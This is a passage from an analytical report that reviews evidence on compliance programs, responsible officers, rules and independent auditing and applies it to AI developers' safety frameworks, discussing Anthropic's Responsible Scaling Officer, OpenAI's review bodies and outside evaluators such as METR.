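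Grilli and colleagues suggest that not having a compliance program may contribute to criminal prosecutions. Their figures are weak evidence for this, because very small firms seldom have formal programs whether or not they commit crimes, and prosecutors may be more lenient towards companies with programs.

### Does the reward invite cosmetic programs?

Krawiec argued that if breaking the law is profitable, a company can copy the visible features of a good program, collect the legal benefit and go on breaking the law. On this account, honest companies lose out because they have to buy costly procedures of doubtful value in case a court punishes them for having fewer than their competitors.

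Her argument assumes the legal benefit is worth having. That benefit looks tiny in the sentencing record, but prosecutors also consider a company's program when they decide whether to charge the company at all. In 2012 the US Justice Department charged Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley employee who had bribed a government official, but did not prosecute the bank. *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (Chen and Soltes, 2018) reports that Peterson had received seven compliance training sessions and 35 reminders. He said people could give their names at the start of a training call and then quietly hang up.

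The benefit is not guaranteed. Siemens paid American authorities $800 million in 2008, in a case where prosecutors repeatedly criticized its "paper program." But the incentive remains. DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that the Justice Department now has a single policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. The department still expects companies to have effective programs under that policy, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

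Krawiec's view that companies can easily imitate an effective program has good support. Hui Chen, who advised the Justice Department on compliance programs from 2015 to 2017, saw companies produce large binders of policies with no evidence that they had tested the policies. In 2017 the department published a list of questions that prosecutors might ask, and stated that it was not a checklist. Eugene Soltes, a researcher at Harvard Business School, then saw companies treat the list as a manual for building a program.

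Krawiec also thought that officials would struggle to tell a real program from an imitation, particularly after the fact. Hindsight seems to have helped prosecutors in the Siemens case, though, because the program had already failed. Judging a program is probably harder at a company where nobody has uncovered a crime. Anyone who assesses an AI developer's framework before a disaster has the same difficulty.

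It is less clear how many companies want a cosmetic program. Krawiec gives two possible motives. Breaking the law may be profitable because penalties are low or detection is unlikely, or managers may benefit personally while the company bears most of the losses. But she believes most managers are committed to preventing violations. If she is right, the reward may mainly waste money, with the extra crime confined to a minority of companies.

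### Programs and recorded violations

Krawiec reviewed the evidence in 2003 and found only three large studies that compared companies' compliance procedures with their records of breaking the law. None showed that the procedures helped. In one of them, M. Cash Mathews looked at the actions that four federal agencies took against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980. Mathews found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations, but those codes predated the 1991 guidelines.

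McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) tested the guidelines more directly. Krawiec reports that they followed companies over time and compared each company's compliance program with its violations of federal workplace safety rules. They measured every feature the guidelines recommend except having a specific person in charge, which may matter more than training. The programs made no difference to how often companies broke the rules. Less profitable companies had more violations.

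McKendall and her colleagues also found that willful and repeat violations were more common at companies with the recommended features. Because managers are especially likely to know about such violations, the researchers suspected that some companies were using their programs to hide managers' involvement or reduce their own liability.

A more innocent explanation is that effective programs produce written records of hazards. To call a violation willful, an inspector generally needs evidence that the employer knew about the problem or didn't care. Those records may provide that evidence even if the workplace is no more dangerous than others.

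Some later evidence is more encouraging. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed the records of a large provider of corporate hotlines. Companies whose employees reported more problems internally tended to face fewer lawsuits and government fines afterwards. This finding is about how much employees use a hotline, so a company that installs one and gets no calls may see no benefit.

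### Why the violation counts can mislead

Researchers can count only the violations that someone detects:

*recorded violations = actual violations × chance of detection*

Suppose a company commits 100 violations a year and detects 20% of them, so it records 20. It then adopts a good compliance program, which cuts violations to 60 and raises the detection rate to 50%, so it records 30. A researcher who looked only at the records would conclude that the program had increased wrongdoing by half, when wrongdoing had fallen by 40%.

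The problem is milder when government inspectors do the counting, as in the workplace safety study, but it remains because a program may teach employees their rights and so lead more of them to call an inspector.

Hotline call counts are ambiguous in the same way. Chen and Soltes point out that a rise in calls may mean that misconduct is increasing or employees have become more comfortable reporting it. They recommend testing the hotline with fake calls, surveying employees about whether they would use it, and then separating the possible causes statistically. Counts of adverse findings at an AI developer need to be interpreted with similar care.

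Companies with compliance programs may also differ in other ways from those without them. The military contractors adopted theirs because of a scandal, and since 2000 judges have ordered about a fifth of convicted organizations to set one up. Cases like these make programs look worse than they are. But careful managers may adopt a program and also do many other things that prevent crime, which makes programs look better than they are. We don't know which effect is larger.

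The best test would be to assign programs at random, or to introduce them at different times in otherwise similar offices. Without such experiments, the violation studies are good evidence that having a program on paper does not guarantee much. They are weak evidence that programs in general do nothing, because they mix serious programs with cosmetic ones, and a real benefit at some companies could disappear in the average.

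### Pressure from outside and commitment at the top

Researchers have had more success explaining why some programs are more serious than others. *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran, 1999) found that outside factors had more influence on a program's scope, roughly the number of elements it had. Senior managers' commitment to ethics had more influence on whether the program relied on shared values or on rules and discipline.

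The same three researchers used surveys and archival records in *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance*, also from 1999. Their results generally supported the prediction that outside pressure encourages procedures that are easy to keep separate from a company's ordinary work. Commitment from senior managers can produce those too, but it also encourages procedures that affect the work itself. A company under pressure from regulators might therefore write a code and open a hotline, while one whose leaders care about ethics might also consider it when deciding promotions.

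This suggests a limit to what laws like California's SB 53 can do alone. They can probably ensure that every large AI developer has a framework with the expected sections. It will be harder to make a chief executive take an adverse finding seriously, though penalties and public scrutiny may help.

Treviño and colleagues (1999), in *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, surveyed staff at six large American companies. Programs based on values worked best, particularly where leaders were committed to ethics and treated employees fairly. Employees' belief that a program existed to protect top management from blame was among the most harmful factors. Power's secondary risk management may therefore weaken a procedure, because staff who see it as legal protection for their bosses have less reason to cooperate with it.

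*When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk* (MacLean, Litzky and Holderness) reports a similar pattern among 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial industries. Where companies had adopted ethics programs without putting them into practice, employees were more cynical, saw the program as less legitimate and behaved less ethically.

A cynical employee may describe every part of the company unfavorably in these surveys, including its ethics program, so the link between bad programs and bad behavior may partly reflect employees' cynicism. The surveys are better evidence of what employees believe about a program than of how much crime it prevents.

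The Australian evidence covers far more companies. For *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*, Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of Australia's largest businesses about their procedures for obeying competition and consumer law. In a further analysis of the survey in 2009, they concluded that formal systems may make some difference to how well a company manages compliance, but that managers' commitment, their oversight and the company's resources mattered at least as much. The companies were describing their own management, so this evidence too does not show that those with formal systems broke the law less often.

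### Counting activity instead of results

Many companies do not know whether their programs work. Langevoort, in *Cultures of Compliance*, quotes a compliance officer who said of the company's large program, "We just don't know if it works." Chen and Soltes cite a survey in which only 70% of companies tried to measure effectiveness, and only a third of those were confident they were using the right measures.

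The most common measure of training was the share of employees who completed it. A company might consider the training a success if 90% or 95% finished. But Peterson's record at Morgan Stanley would have counted in the program's favor under this measure. Chen and Soltes suggest measuring whether employees understand the rules better and act differently after the course.

Chen and Soltes give the example of two companies that each punish five employees in a year. Both can report five disciplinary cases, but if five employees broke the rules at the first company and 50 did at the second, only the first has punished everyone responsible. Chen and Soltes also saw companies punish junior staff and protect high earners.

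AI developers could easily make the same mistakes. A developer can report how many evaluations it ran, how many hours outside experts spent on a model or how many staff took safety training, but none of these figures shows how many dangerous abilities the tests missed. If a developer reports that it resolved five safety concerns before a release, readers also need to know how many concerns staff raised in total.

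A company that tracks only completed compliance steps can spend more every year without learning which steps to keep. Completed steps are easy to count, however, and measuring results may embarrass the company.

### A respectable program can provide cover

An ineffective compliance program wastes money, and it can also do harm if people trust it. MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, studied a large financial services firm where deceptive sales practices had become widespread. The firm had kept its compliance program separate from the daily business of selling. The program made the firm look legitimate to outsiders, which helped the misconduct become a normal part of the job.

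Suppose a salesperson misleads customers about an investment. A regulator or a worried director might ask how the firm controls its sales staff if it has no compliance program, but if it has a well-known one, they may assume the compliance department is already dealing with the problem. If the sales staff can see that the firm rewards sales and that nobody enforces its code of conduct, the program has reduced outside scrutiny without replacing it.

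MacLean and Behnam built a theory from this single case, which cannot show how often programs have this effect. Volkswagen may be a second example. *Cadillac Compliance Breakdown* notes that the company had a "comprehensive" program while it was cheating on emissions tests. But to conclude that the program helped hide the fraud, we would need to know whether it made regulators trust Volkswagen more.

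The equivalent danger with an AI developer is that a government or customer does less of its own testing because the developer has a respected safety framework. This danger is greatest when the safety team is well regarded outside the company but has little influence inside it.

### Three questions for an AI safety framework

The Justice Department now asks prosecutors to look beyond a program's visible features. The current guidance is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which still guided assessments in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite reduced enforcement strong compliance programs remain essential*. Utah State University's *US DOJ Evaluation "Hallmarks Summary"* lists its three main questions:

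- Is the program well designed?
- Does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith?
- Does it work in practice?

The 2024 revision also added questions about how companies manage the risks of AI and other new technology, according to *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*, a department speech on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The three questions are a useful test for a safety framework, even though prosecutors use the guidance in criminal cases and releasing a dangerous model may not be a crime.

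A typical framework does fairly well on design. Prosecutors look for a program that targets the misconduct most likely in the company's line of business, and the frameworks concentrate on specific dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Their weak point is that some do not state what would make the company stop.

Good faith is harder to judge from the document. In 2017 the department asked, among other things, whether compliance concerns had led a company to stop or change any deals, and how often compliance staff left. An AI developer could answer the same questions about releases and safety staff. OpenAI could cite its pause in some training after the Astra tests, but it would also have to explain what happened to its preparedness team.

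A framework is a plan, so it cannot by itself show whether it works in practice. The developer would need to show that its tests detect dangerous abilities and that its safeguards hold up against determined attackers. Audits will help only if the auditors check both of these themselves. *Regulator-required Corporate Compliance Program Audits* (Parker, 2003) found that audits in Australia were useful mainly because they made managers review and improve their own systems. Such reviews are worthwhile, but they give outsiders less assurance than the word "audit" suggests.

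Compliance programs mostly control employees who might break the rules against their employer's stated wishes, but the leaders of an AI company make the final decision to release a model. The evidence on these programs therefore applies better to an engineer who skips a test than to a chief executive who overrules a committee. The sentencing guidelines make the same distinction, since a company generally loses the discount for having a compliance program if senior managers took part in the crime.

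The other difference is how much failure a company can tolerate. *Purpose-Driven Compliance* (Martinez, 2026) observes that many companies design their programs assuming that perfect compliance is impossible. A bank with millions of transactions can accept a few violations and correct them afterwards. An AI developer can take that approach to minor misuse of its models, but it would be a poor way to manage a release that could help someone kill thousands of people.

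## Does naming a responsible person work better than rules and training?

The workplace safety study that found no benefit from compliance programs left out one recommended feature, having a specific person in charge. The best evidence on that feature comes from American employers' attempts to bring more women and black people into management. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) found that putting a specific person in charge worked better than training and other popular programs.

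A responsibility structure is a named person, office or committee charged with a goal and with monitoring progress towards it. The idea comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that executives with a specialized goal should appoint specialists to pursue it. If nobody has that job, managers with production quotas and financial targets to meet are likely to carry on as before, as Meyer and Rowan would predict.

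### Seven programs in 708 workplaces

Large private employers in the United States must tell the government every year how many men and women of each race they employ in each broad type of job. Kalev and colleagues obtained these reports for 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They also asked each workplace, usually through a personnel manager, when it had adopted any of seven programs. The data cover 16,265 workplace-years, with a median of 25 years per workplace.

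Three of the programs assign responsibility for diversity: a diversity committee of people from different departments, full-time diversity staff, and an affirmative action plan that sets yearly goals for hiring and promotion, usually with an officer to track them. Two others, diversity training and evaluations of managers' diversity efforts, are meant to reduce managers' bias. The last two, networking and mentoring, are meant to make women and minority employees less isolated.

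Kalev and colleagues used fixed effects, a statistical method that compares each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a program. A workplace's industry or location cannot explain the results, because these stay the same throughout. The researchers also controlled for national trends and for changes in factors such as workplace size, legal troubles and the local labor force.

The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group while a program was in place. A dash means no statistically clear change.

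| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity training | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity evaluations | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |

Only the committees and the full-time staff helped all three groups. Training helped none of them, but 39% of the workplaces were using it by 2002, while 19% had committees and 11% had full-time staff.

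These are changes in odds, which are easy to mistake for changes in the share of jobs:

*odds = share ÷ (1 − share)*

Kalev and colleagues illustrate the difference between odds and share with white men, whose odds of holding management jobs fell by 8% under an affirmative action plan. If white men held 70% of those jobs beforehand, their share would fall to about 68%, and if they held 50%, it would fall to about 48%. The exact drop depends on the starting share.

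The effects were modest in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, and the share who were white women from 23% to 26%. The data put every job above first-line supervisor into one category, so they don't show whether the new managers reached senior posts.

### Better results from the same training

The other programs also had better results in workplaces with a responsibility structure. Mentoring was associated with an increase of roughly 35% in black women's odds of being in management in these workplaces, but made no clear difference in workplaces without one. Training and evaluations had better results for white women when there was a responsibility structure, and networking had less negative results for black men.

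That makes four clear improvements out of twelve combinations of program and group, which is more than chance would usually produce. But it does not show that a responsible person can make every ineffective program work.

Federal contractors provide another comparison, because a company with a large enough contract must write an affirmative action plan and put somebody in charge of it. Signing a contract did not by itself increase the share of women or black people in management. A compliance review, in which officials examined what the contractor had done, raised the odds of being in management by about 8% for both white women and black men. Only about a third of the contractors had ever been reviewed.

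One possible reason is that employers improved their numbers before bidding for a contract and so had less room to improve afterwards. But some contractors never wrote the required plan, which suggests that a duty to name a responsible person does little if nobody checks.

Among federal contractors, diversity training was associated with higher odds of white women and black men being in management, while among other employers it was associated with lower odds for white and black women. Kalev and colleagues think this is because contractors typically make someone responsible for compliance, though contractors may also have taken training more seriously because the government might check on them.

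### What the responsible people did

The statistics cannot show what a diversity manager does all day. Dobbin and Kalev studied this in *Why Firms Need Diversity Managers and Task Forces* through interviews at 89 companies in and around Atlanta, Boston, Chicago and San Francisco.

The main explanation was that diversity managers question other managers' decisions. One diversity manager at an electronics company near Boston described asking hiring managers, "why this person, why not that person?" A manager who expects that question may consider more candidates before choosing. Psychologists call this concern about being judged evaluation apprehension, and in laboratory studies it reduces bias in simulated hiring.

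Diversity managers also check that departments are using a new recruitment method, and they review hiring and promotion figures, sometimes every month, to see which units are falling behind. A committee that meets monthly cannot watch individual decisions as closely. But if its members run departments, they can put its solutions into practice there.

The accounting firm Deloitte & Touche shows how this can work. In the early 1990s its chairman, Mike Cook, noticed that women made up half of the firm's recruits but were leaving much faster than men. He set up and chaired a task force, which found that women lacked mentors and were not getting the best assignments. Each local office then had to set yearly goals and choose its own way of meeting them, and the firm circulated the results so that offices could compare themselves. Between 1993 and 1999 the number of women partners in the United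 States rose from 88 to 246.

Deloitte succeeded, but it had an unusually committed chairman, and many of the people Dobbin and Kalev interviewed were describing the value of their own jobs. The interviews show how a responsible person might change decisions, but they are weaker evidence that one did.

A responsibility structure can also decay. Dobbin and Kalev argue that affirmative action plans lost much of their force after the Reagan administration weakened enforcement in the 1980s. Many companies moved the work to a legal or compliance office that had no part in hiring. Outside law firms wrote the plans, and companies kept them confidential because the figures could help someone suing for discrimination. A manager at a food company said its plan "doesn't really drive anything" and sat on file in case of an audit. The chief diversity officer of a California technology company did not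 know who its affirmative action officer was.

These companies still had a plan, and some still had a person responsible for it, but that person no longer saw the decisions the plan was meant to influence.

### When rules backfire

A company that can't rely on its managers' judgement could try to limit their discretion with rules. Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev (2015), in *Rage against the Iron Cage*, tested this approach using data on 816 workplaces from the same survey. They looked at three kinds of rule: job tests for management posts, written performance ratings, and grievance procedures.

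None of the three increased diversity on average, and all of them had some negative effects. Job tests did worst. In workplaces with neither a federal contract nor a diversity manager, the tests reduced the share of management jobs held by each of seven groups of women and minorities by between 10% and 17%. (These are relative changes, so a 10% reduction would take a group from 20% of the jobs to 18%.)

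Dobbin and colleagues think managers resent such rules and find ways around them. At the meatpacking company Swift in the 1950s, for example, white managers told black workers they had failed a test that nobody had scored, and promoted white workers who had not taken it. The statistical study did not measure resentment directly, so their explanation is an interpretation.

Monitoring reduced the damage. The negative effects of job tests disappeared in workplaces with a federal contract. In workplaces with a diversity manager, they disappeared for every group except black men and black women. Across all the rules and groups in the analysis, monitoring clearly improved the result in 27 of 80 comparisons and clearly worsened it in three.

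The prospect of a government review made these rules work better. Completed reviews helped some groups directly but did not have this effect. This fits the idea that people behave differently when they expect someone to ask for their reasons. It is also some of the best evidence that a procedure can work as a deterrent even if it produces no adverse findings.

Some companies sent managers to recruit at women's colleges or historically black colleges, and these programs increased diversity whether or not anyone monitored them. In the average workplace, special recruitment of women raised white women's share of management jobs from 22.0% to 24.3%. Dobbin and colleagues suggest that people who help pursue a goal come to believe in it. An AI developer could apply this by having engineers help design the dangerous-capability tests for their own models, as long as someone else judges the results.

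### Did the programs cause the change?

Companies chose their own programs, and the kind of company that appoints a diversity manager may be improving anyway. Fixed effects remove only differences between companies that stay constant over time. A new chief executive who cared about diversity might appoint a diversity manager and also tell everyone to promote more women, and the effect of those instructions would be attributed to the manager.

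Kalev and colleagues tried to detect this by checking whether diversity had begun to change two or three years before a program started, and for the most part it had not. They also got similar results when they repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted a given program at some point. A check for early changes in the 2015 study did find some, but the overall pattern held. These checks would not detect a chief executive who started the program and made other changes in the same year.

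The statistical results also all come from largely the same workplaces, so the later analyses do not independently confirm the first. The results for affirmative action plans are the least stable. The first analysis found gains for white women and black men, while Dobbin and Kalev's later one found gains for white women and black women. The evidence for committees and full-time staff is stronger because the gains were larger and appeared in both analyses.

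More importantly for AI, the survey also didn't record how much power a workplace's diversity manager had, only whether it had one. The average therefore combines managers who could delay a promotion with managers who could only write memos, so we can't tell how much of the effect depended on authority. The government thought authority was important, and its rules for contractors call for an officer with "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" needed to do the job.

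### A goal that nobody can count

A diversity manager can check whether the share of managers who are women has risen, but a safety officer has no comparable figure for catastrophic risk. Suppose each of ten AI developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and appointing a responsible officer halves that chance. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe over ten years would rise from about 37% to about 61%. The officers would have prevented a great deal of expected harm, but a decade without a catastrophe would be unsurprising with or without them.

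This makes it hard for researchers to tell whether naming a responsible officer works. It also weakens the officers, because much of what Dobbin and Kalev describe depends on data. A diversity manager can show a department head that the department hired none of six qualified women, but a safety officer who tells a product team that its model is too dangerous has to rely on tests and judgement, both of which the team can dispute.

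Partial measures would help, such as the share of planted flaws that reviewers catch, or the time a team takes to fix a serious weakness once someone reports it. They would still provide little information about dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

### Responsibility without authority

Technology companies appointed people to be responsible for AI ethics well before they published safety frameworks. Two interview studies show what happened when those people had a goal but little power.

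Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and money and prioritized launching on schedule. Ethics staff generally could not require a change before launch, so they had to persuade people. Some avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help make a better product instead.

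Persuasion was also harder because teams worked towards numerical targets such as revenue or user engagement. An ethics worker who wanted to slow something down needed equally precise evidence of harm, which seldom existed. Companies also reorganized often (one intern had three bosses in three months), which broke up the relationships that the ethics staff relied on.

The responsibility could be a personal burden. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he spoke up. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but a team can't influence product managers who don't know it exists, just as a diversity manager couldn't influence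 hiring managers who didn't know the company had one.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found a similar gap between finding a problem and getting it fixed. They interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. The interviewees had a good deal of control over measurement, which did not interfere with anyone else's work, but much less over product changes. One was told before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

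Some of the ethics staff accepted this arrangement. They saw their job as providing good information, and thought product managers should make the final decision because they also had to consider cost and usefulness. This division of labor is reasonable for a small flaw in an otherwise useful product, but much less so if the flaw could contribute to a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

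Formal procedures did help. At some companies, ethics reviews were optional until senior leaders supported them, and then became required before release. Teams then expected the review and had to think about possible harms earlier. Ahlawat and colleagues found that required reviews gave ethics staff more power in negotiations, though product teams still owned the decision. Naming a responsible person and setting rules can therefore work together, because the person has more power when a rule requires the product team to consult them.

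People with bad experiences may have been more willing to give interviews. However, many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined because of confidentiality agreements, and some of them may have had worse experiences. The interviews in both studies also took place before the first safety framework appeared, and they were mostly about problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users.

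### What AI developers' responsible officers can do

On paper, the most senior safety posts are now much stronger, as a comparison with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shows.

| | Diversity manager | AI ethics staff, 2022–2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose decisions the person checks | Hiring managers' | Product teams' | The company's, including the chief executive's |
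| Power over the decision | Mostly to ask for reasons and report upwards | Mostly to advise | To approve it, jointly with the chief executive |
| Measure of progress | Share of managers from each group | Disputed measures of fairness | None for catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's officer has more formal power than most diversity managers but a harder person to check. A diversity manager questions people lower in the company and can appeal to executives if those people refuse to answer. Anthropic's officer must be willing to disagree with the chief executive, and would then have to turn to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer has a veto if both signatures are necessary, but is only a senior adviser if the chief executive's view prevails when they disagree.

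Seniority helps with this. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Product managers would all have known who he was, and he was unlikely to lose his standing in a reorganization. But an officer who also leads the company's research may be judging his own work, which would make him less independent.

OpenAI relies more on a committee, its Safety Advisory Group. Like members of a diversity task force, the group's members can take its conclusions back to their own teams. The group recommends and others decide, as with the ethics staff, but unlike many of those staff, it has a formal place in the release process.

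A committee also needs people who do the daily work between its meetings. Whether OpenAI still has its preparedness team is in dispute. If the team is gone, OpenAI may have kept the committee but lost the equivalent of a diversity manager. If the team remains, its effectiveness depends on whether product teams still have to answer its questions.

The employment studies support giving someone clear responsibility for safety, especially since it costs little compared with training a frontier model. They give much less support to the idea that a title alone is enough. A developer could provide better evidence of the post's authority by publishing, after a delay if necessary, how often its responsible officer or committee first opposed a release and what happened next. If the officer had objected to five releases and the company had changed four of them, outsiders would have some reason to think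 the authority was real, but they could conclude much less from a record with no objections.

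## What do independence and resources change?

Anthropic's responsible officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group both judge models that their employer wants to sell. The obvious remedy is an independent reviewer, but a reviewer can be independent in some ways and not in others. Independence depends on who selects, pays and can dismiss the reviewer, what the reviewer may see, and who controls what they publish.

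An evaluator may have independence or access to information without having both. A university biologist who tests a model may be independent of the developer but see only the results it chooses to show her. An auditor working in the company's office may read every internal document but lose the contract if the report is harsh.

Even an independent reviewer will miss problems without enough staff, time or expertise. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, signed the work off without reading the reports.

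The best evidence on what happens when somebody changes these arrangements comes from factory pollution in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The written safeguards looked strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports.

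Regulators, auditors and factories nevertheless agreed that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid only about 24,000 (roughly $480), so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They picked about half at random and changed four things for them during 2009 and 2010:

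- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to their accuracy.

They measured accuracy by comparing the auditor's reading with the recheck, or backcheck, and averaging the differences over the pollutants:

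*difference = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of backcheck readings*

A score of zero meant that the two agreed, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 52,500.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers had some of these plants rechecked too, without warning the auditors. The old audits turned out to be close to useless. Auditors had reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the rechecks were above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. The auditors seem to have invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

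Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for some of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

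The dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest audit because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Accurate reports would probably have changed much less if the regulator never acted on them.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, backchecks and accuracy pay. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone. They also doubted that some parts would work without the rest, because each closes a loophole that the others leave open.

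If the regulator had introduced only the backchecks, plants would still have chosen their auditors, so a reputation for leniency would still have won business. If it had only raised the fee, an auditor could have kept the extra money and also taken a side payment from the plant. If it had only assigned auditors at random, the fee might still have been too low to pay for the measurements.

Two findings bear on the effects of individual parts of the new system. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. Auditors who had recently been backchecked at a plant under the old system also became more accurate at such plants, perhaps because they realized that their work there might be checked too. The researchers did not randomize either of these, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

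An AI developer therefore can't adopt one part of the package and cite Gujarat as evidence that it will work. For example, a company might give an outside reviewer excellent access but still choose the reviewer and keep the right to end the arrangement. Nobody has tested that combination in the same way.

Pollution is also much easier to audit than a frontier model. Competent teams that sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but they can study the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous. Gujarat had 42 audit firms available in the first year, while only a handful of organizations can currently assess the most advanced AI systems. The concern about low audit prices does apply to AI. If a review costs far less than the tests it is supposed to include, someone is probably skipping tests, so it would be useful to know how many staff hours and how much computing power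 an AI evaluation used.

### Three lines of defense

Banks have a standard way of placing reviewers within the organization, known as the three lines of defense. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes the first line as the managers who make the product and handle its everyday risks. The second is the risk and compliance staff who advise and challenge those managers. The third is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else is managing risk properly. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, not its executives.

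Most large companies say they use the system. In a 2021 survey of chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of financial institutions had adopted it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk. Some research covers internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units, but this doesn't show that fewer things went wrong.

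More is known about how the system fails. Schuett draws on Arndorfer and Minto, who in 2015 identified four weaknesses that had contributed to past failures:

- Managers often have more to gain from profits than from reducing risk.
- Risk staff work too closely with those managers and come to share their attitudes.
- Risk staff often lack the skills to challenge what the managers are doing.
- Internal audit depends on the knowledge and experience of the individuals who do it, which may be inadequate.

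The first two problems concern independence and the last two concern expertise, so a company could fix either pair and still have the other.

Other critics point out that risk staff may not realize they are seeing only what managers choose to show them. Several layers of checking can also create a false sense of security, because each group assumes that another has found the problems. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account of how good faith allows an empty procedure to persist.

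In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that AI companies should have the third line anyway. Internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and give whistleblowers someone to contact. He concedes that they would slow the company down, that senior management could capture them, and that they might not recognize bad practices.

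Confidentiality strengthens the case for internal auditors, who can see trade secrets and dangerous test results that a company would hesitate to show an outsider. But the company still pays the auditor's salary, so the auditor's independence depends heavily on whether the board or the chief executive decides the auditor's pay, promotion and dismissal.

### OpenAI's two review bodies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group most resembles a bank's risk staff, because its members know the technology but can only make recommendations. OpenAI selects, pays and can remove them, and some may run teams that are waiting for the release under review.

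The board's Safety and Security Committee is more independent. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was a member. By that September he had left, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was its chair. OpenAI said then that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

OpenAI also announced that its leadership would brief the committee on the safety tests. This is the information problem that critics found in banks. Directors who meet occasionally cannot run the tests themselves, and they may not know what is missing from a briefing. The committee has more authority than the advisory group, but it depends on management for much of the knowledge that the group already has.

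An internal audit team that reported to the committee could narrow that gap. It could read the original test results, talk to the people who ran the tests and tell the directors about doubts that were left out of the summary. It would need its own staff with enough technical skill to do this.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in giving outsiders access. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to providing this access whether or not other companies did.

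The arrangement began the next month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR as the first team with this access, and SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as other evaluators. Besides financial independence, Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

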